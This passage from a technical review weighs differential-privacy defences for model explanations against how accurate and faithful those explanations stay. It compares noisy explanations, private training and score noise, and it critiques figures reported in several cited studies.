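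Finally, the owner could reserve fuller explanations for trusted users. In Manna and Sett's proposed system, a physician receives the predicted label and the noisy map over an encrypted channel, and the patient sees them only after the physician approves. An owner could give the physician the exact map instead, but an attacker could later obtain it. Oksuz and colleagues describe several attacks in which the attacker obtains an explanation made for someone else, because the recipient shared it or a thief took it. Limiting the attacker's own queries would not prevent this.

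### Noisy explanations that protect people's data

Most experiments on noisy explanations test methods that protect records rather than the gradient. The most carefully analysed method, by Patel and colleagues, fits a linear explanation to labelled data and adds noise at each step of the fitting. The table shows how much its local surrogate error exceeded that of the best linear explanation, averaged over 1,000 inputs with δ = 0.000001.

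| Data | Records | Extra error, ε = 0.01 | Extra error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 12,156 | 0.014 | 0.0022 |
| Census records | 1,494,974 | 0.0057 | 0.00026 |
| Film reviews | 8.8 million | 0.0027 | 0.00043 |

Ten times the privacy budget reduced the extra error by a factor of 6 to 22. These errors should be compared with the error of a blank explanation, which is also small. To limit the sensitivity, the method gives a record at distance d from the input a weight of at most 1/(2d(d + 1)). If two film reviews typically differ in 50 of the 500 words in the vocabulary, d is about 7 and the weight is at most 0.009. With labels of +1 and −1, a blank explanation would then have an error of at most about 0.009. An extra error of 0.0027 is large compared with that limit, while 0.00043 is about a twentieth of it.

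At ε = 0.1, an average of 3.9 of the five most influential words in a review were also in LIME's top five. For faces, the explanation maps began to look meaningful at an ε of about 0.07.

Patel and colleagues also reduced use of the privacy budget by reusing earlier explanations. If a new input is very close to one already explained, the service returns the old explanation with no further privacy loss. Otherwise, it privately picks the old explanation that fits best and starts the fitting from there. In tests with 4,500 queries per data set, this reduced the average number of steps from 300 to 149 for reviews and 121 for census records. A version that stops earlier needed only 28 steps for reviews and 43 for census records. The privacy loss of one explanation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so 28 steps cause about 30% as much loss as 300. The first hundred or so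 queries used most of the budget. Once the budget runs out, the service can still build explanations from the old ones, but the new explanations are less accurate.

Only part of this carries over to a secret gradient. The method relies on having many records to mask each one, whereas a photograph has only one gradient at a time. A service could still reuse noisy gradients by storing each one and returning it unchanged for any input within a certain distance. An attacker taking small steps would then learn nothing new from explanations until they left that neighbourhood, but users near its edge would receive an explanation of a somewhat different photograph.

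### The 352 attacks

Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared noise at different stages. They attacked models trained on synthetic data, models trained with DP-SGD, and ordinary models with noise added to their explanations. The attacker sees only an explanation and uses a second network to guess a person's sex, race or age group. The researchers used four data sets, on income, credit, reoffending and hospital readmission, and four explanation methods: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME.

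| Defence | Attacks | Attacks it weakened | Largest fall in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic training data | 96 | 48% | 9 |
| Private training, ε from 0.01 to 5 | 128 | 44% | 37 |
| Noise on explanations | 128 | 93% | 49 |

The 93% figure is correct only for the 128 attacks on noisy explanations, though the paper at one point applies it to all 352. The share for all 352 is about 63%.

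The result for private training is not very informative, because the private models had learned hardly anything. On the income data they were at most about 76% accurate, which a model could achieve by predicting a low income for everyone. On the hospital data, which had two equally common classes, they were 50% accurate. On the other two data sets they were about as accurate as always guessing the more common class, or worse.

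Noise on the explanations left the models' accuracy unchanged, and in most cases three measures of faithfulness barely moved. This seems suspicious, because the same noise reduced the attacks almost to the level of guessing. The way Integrated Gradients works may account for it. The method multiplies each entry by the feature's distance from a baseline, which is often zero. If the data record "male" as 1 and "not male" as 0, the entry for sex is then exactly zero for every woman, and an attacker can read her sex from the explanation. Very little noise would hide this while leaving the rest of the explanation intact. Alternatively, the noise may have swamped the explanations without the faithfulness measures detecting it. In either case, hiding one yes-or-no fact about a person takes far less noise than hiding the direction of a gradient, so the results aren't evidence that noise can stop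 gradient estimation with little loss of accuracy or faithfulness.

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) report a similarly favourable trade-off when defending against attacks that detect whether a photograph was in the training data. They tuned the settings of some explanation methods, and for others they clipped large values, erased weak ones and added Gaussian noise. Leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of "utility" below 3.3%. They measured utility as stability because their fidelity measure gave wildly different ranges for different methods, so the 3.3% doesn't measure how well the explanations still described the model. Their defence also has no formal guarantee.

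### Explaining a privately trained model

Private training adds noise before the model is finished, so any loss of fidelity must come from the model being different or harder to explain. Manna and Sett trained three kinds of network on 6,000 chest X-rays, with and without DP-SGD, at six values of ε from 0.4 to 10. For each image that the private and ordinary versions of a network labelled the same way, they compared the two versions' explanations. Average rank agreement never exceeded 0.32, although the private networks were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones in almost all cases. With Integrated Gradients, more than 45% of pixels had different signs in the two explanations, which is close to chance.

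They conclude that standard explanation methods don't work with private models. This doesn't follow, because a faithful explanation of a different model should be different. Two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points can also produce different maps, so the differences can't be attributed to privacy without that comparison. Their figures are also inconsistent. They report that the two versions' predictions agreed at a level above 0.5 in only about 70% of cases, but two models that are both 95% accurate must give the same label to at least 90% of images.

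Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024) measured fidelity to the model itself in a much broader study, *The privacy-explainability trade-off*. They used 11 image and time-series datasets, seven network designs and nine explanation methods. To test feature removal on images, they replaced patches with the average colour in 100 steps, once from most to least important and once in reverse. A faithful explanation produces a large gap between the two resulting curves. They found that private training made maps harder to read and could reduce their fidelity, and that methods such as LIME and occlusion suffered less than gradient-based ones. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* describes this as "severe deterioration", which is stronger than the study's own summary.

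Differences in accuracy complicate the comparison between the explanations of private and non-private networks. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday photographs, private training at ε = 5 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 87.3% to 59.0%. Saifullah and colleagues say that a much worse network would also have worse explanations. On one time-series data set, both private networks scored exactly 89.21%, which suggests that they gave every input the same label.

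Patel and colleagues' private face classifier was 51% accurate at ε = 0.5, and its explanations scattered importance at random over the picture. With weaker privacy, the pixels around the lips began to count towards "happy". The random-looking explanations at ε = 0.5 may have been quite faithful to the model, since its predictions were close to chance.

### When accuracy hides the damage

The effect on accuracy depends on where the owner adds the noise. Noise on the input or inside the network can change the predicted class, but noise on an explanation can't. In the tests of query defences, noise on the input or inside the network usually lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, while PixelDP's much heavier noise lowered it by 9 to 40 points on ImageNet. Noise on the scores changes the class only if the service picks the class from the noisy scores. The owner can pick it from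 the exact scores instead, but then the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the label, and the label may contradict the noisy scores, as when the service returns "spam" with a score of 0.47.

Random logit scaling preserves every label, but it can make the scores misleading. A model is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are spam. With random scaling, the spammer's original message, which has a true score of 0.599, can receive any score from 0.55 to 0.98. Suppose a company deletes mail that scores above 0.95 and sends the rest of the suspected spam to a folder for checking. If the random multiplier is spread evenly between 0.5 and 10, the company would delete this message 28% of the time, although its true score gives it only a 60% chance of being spam.

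Ordinary additive noise also makes extreme scores too extreme. Suppose a calibrated filter's scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the service adds noise with σ = 0.1. A message with a noisy score of 0.9 then has a true score of about 0.82 on average, because high noisy scores tend to include upward noise. The service can correct for this by moving every noisy score a fifth of the way towards 0.5. This is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

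However, the correction can't restore the information lost to the noise. With the σ of 4.84 that protects a single score at ε = 0.75, the corrected scores would be well calibrated, but nearly all of them would lie between 0.48 and 0.52, too close together to be useful.

Adding new noise to each answer also means that a user can get different explanations for the same input. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* argues that such differences undermine the idea that explanations give the model's true reasons. The service can avoid this by storing the first answer and reusing it, but then the user has no sign that the answer is noisy. The service can at least publish σ and show error bars, since the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on keeping σ secret.

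Manna and Sett decided against noisy scores for their X-ray system because false confidence could mislead a doctor. Their system returns only the label, so the doctor cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one.
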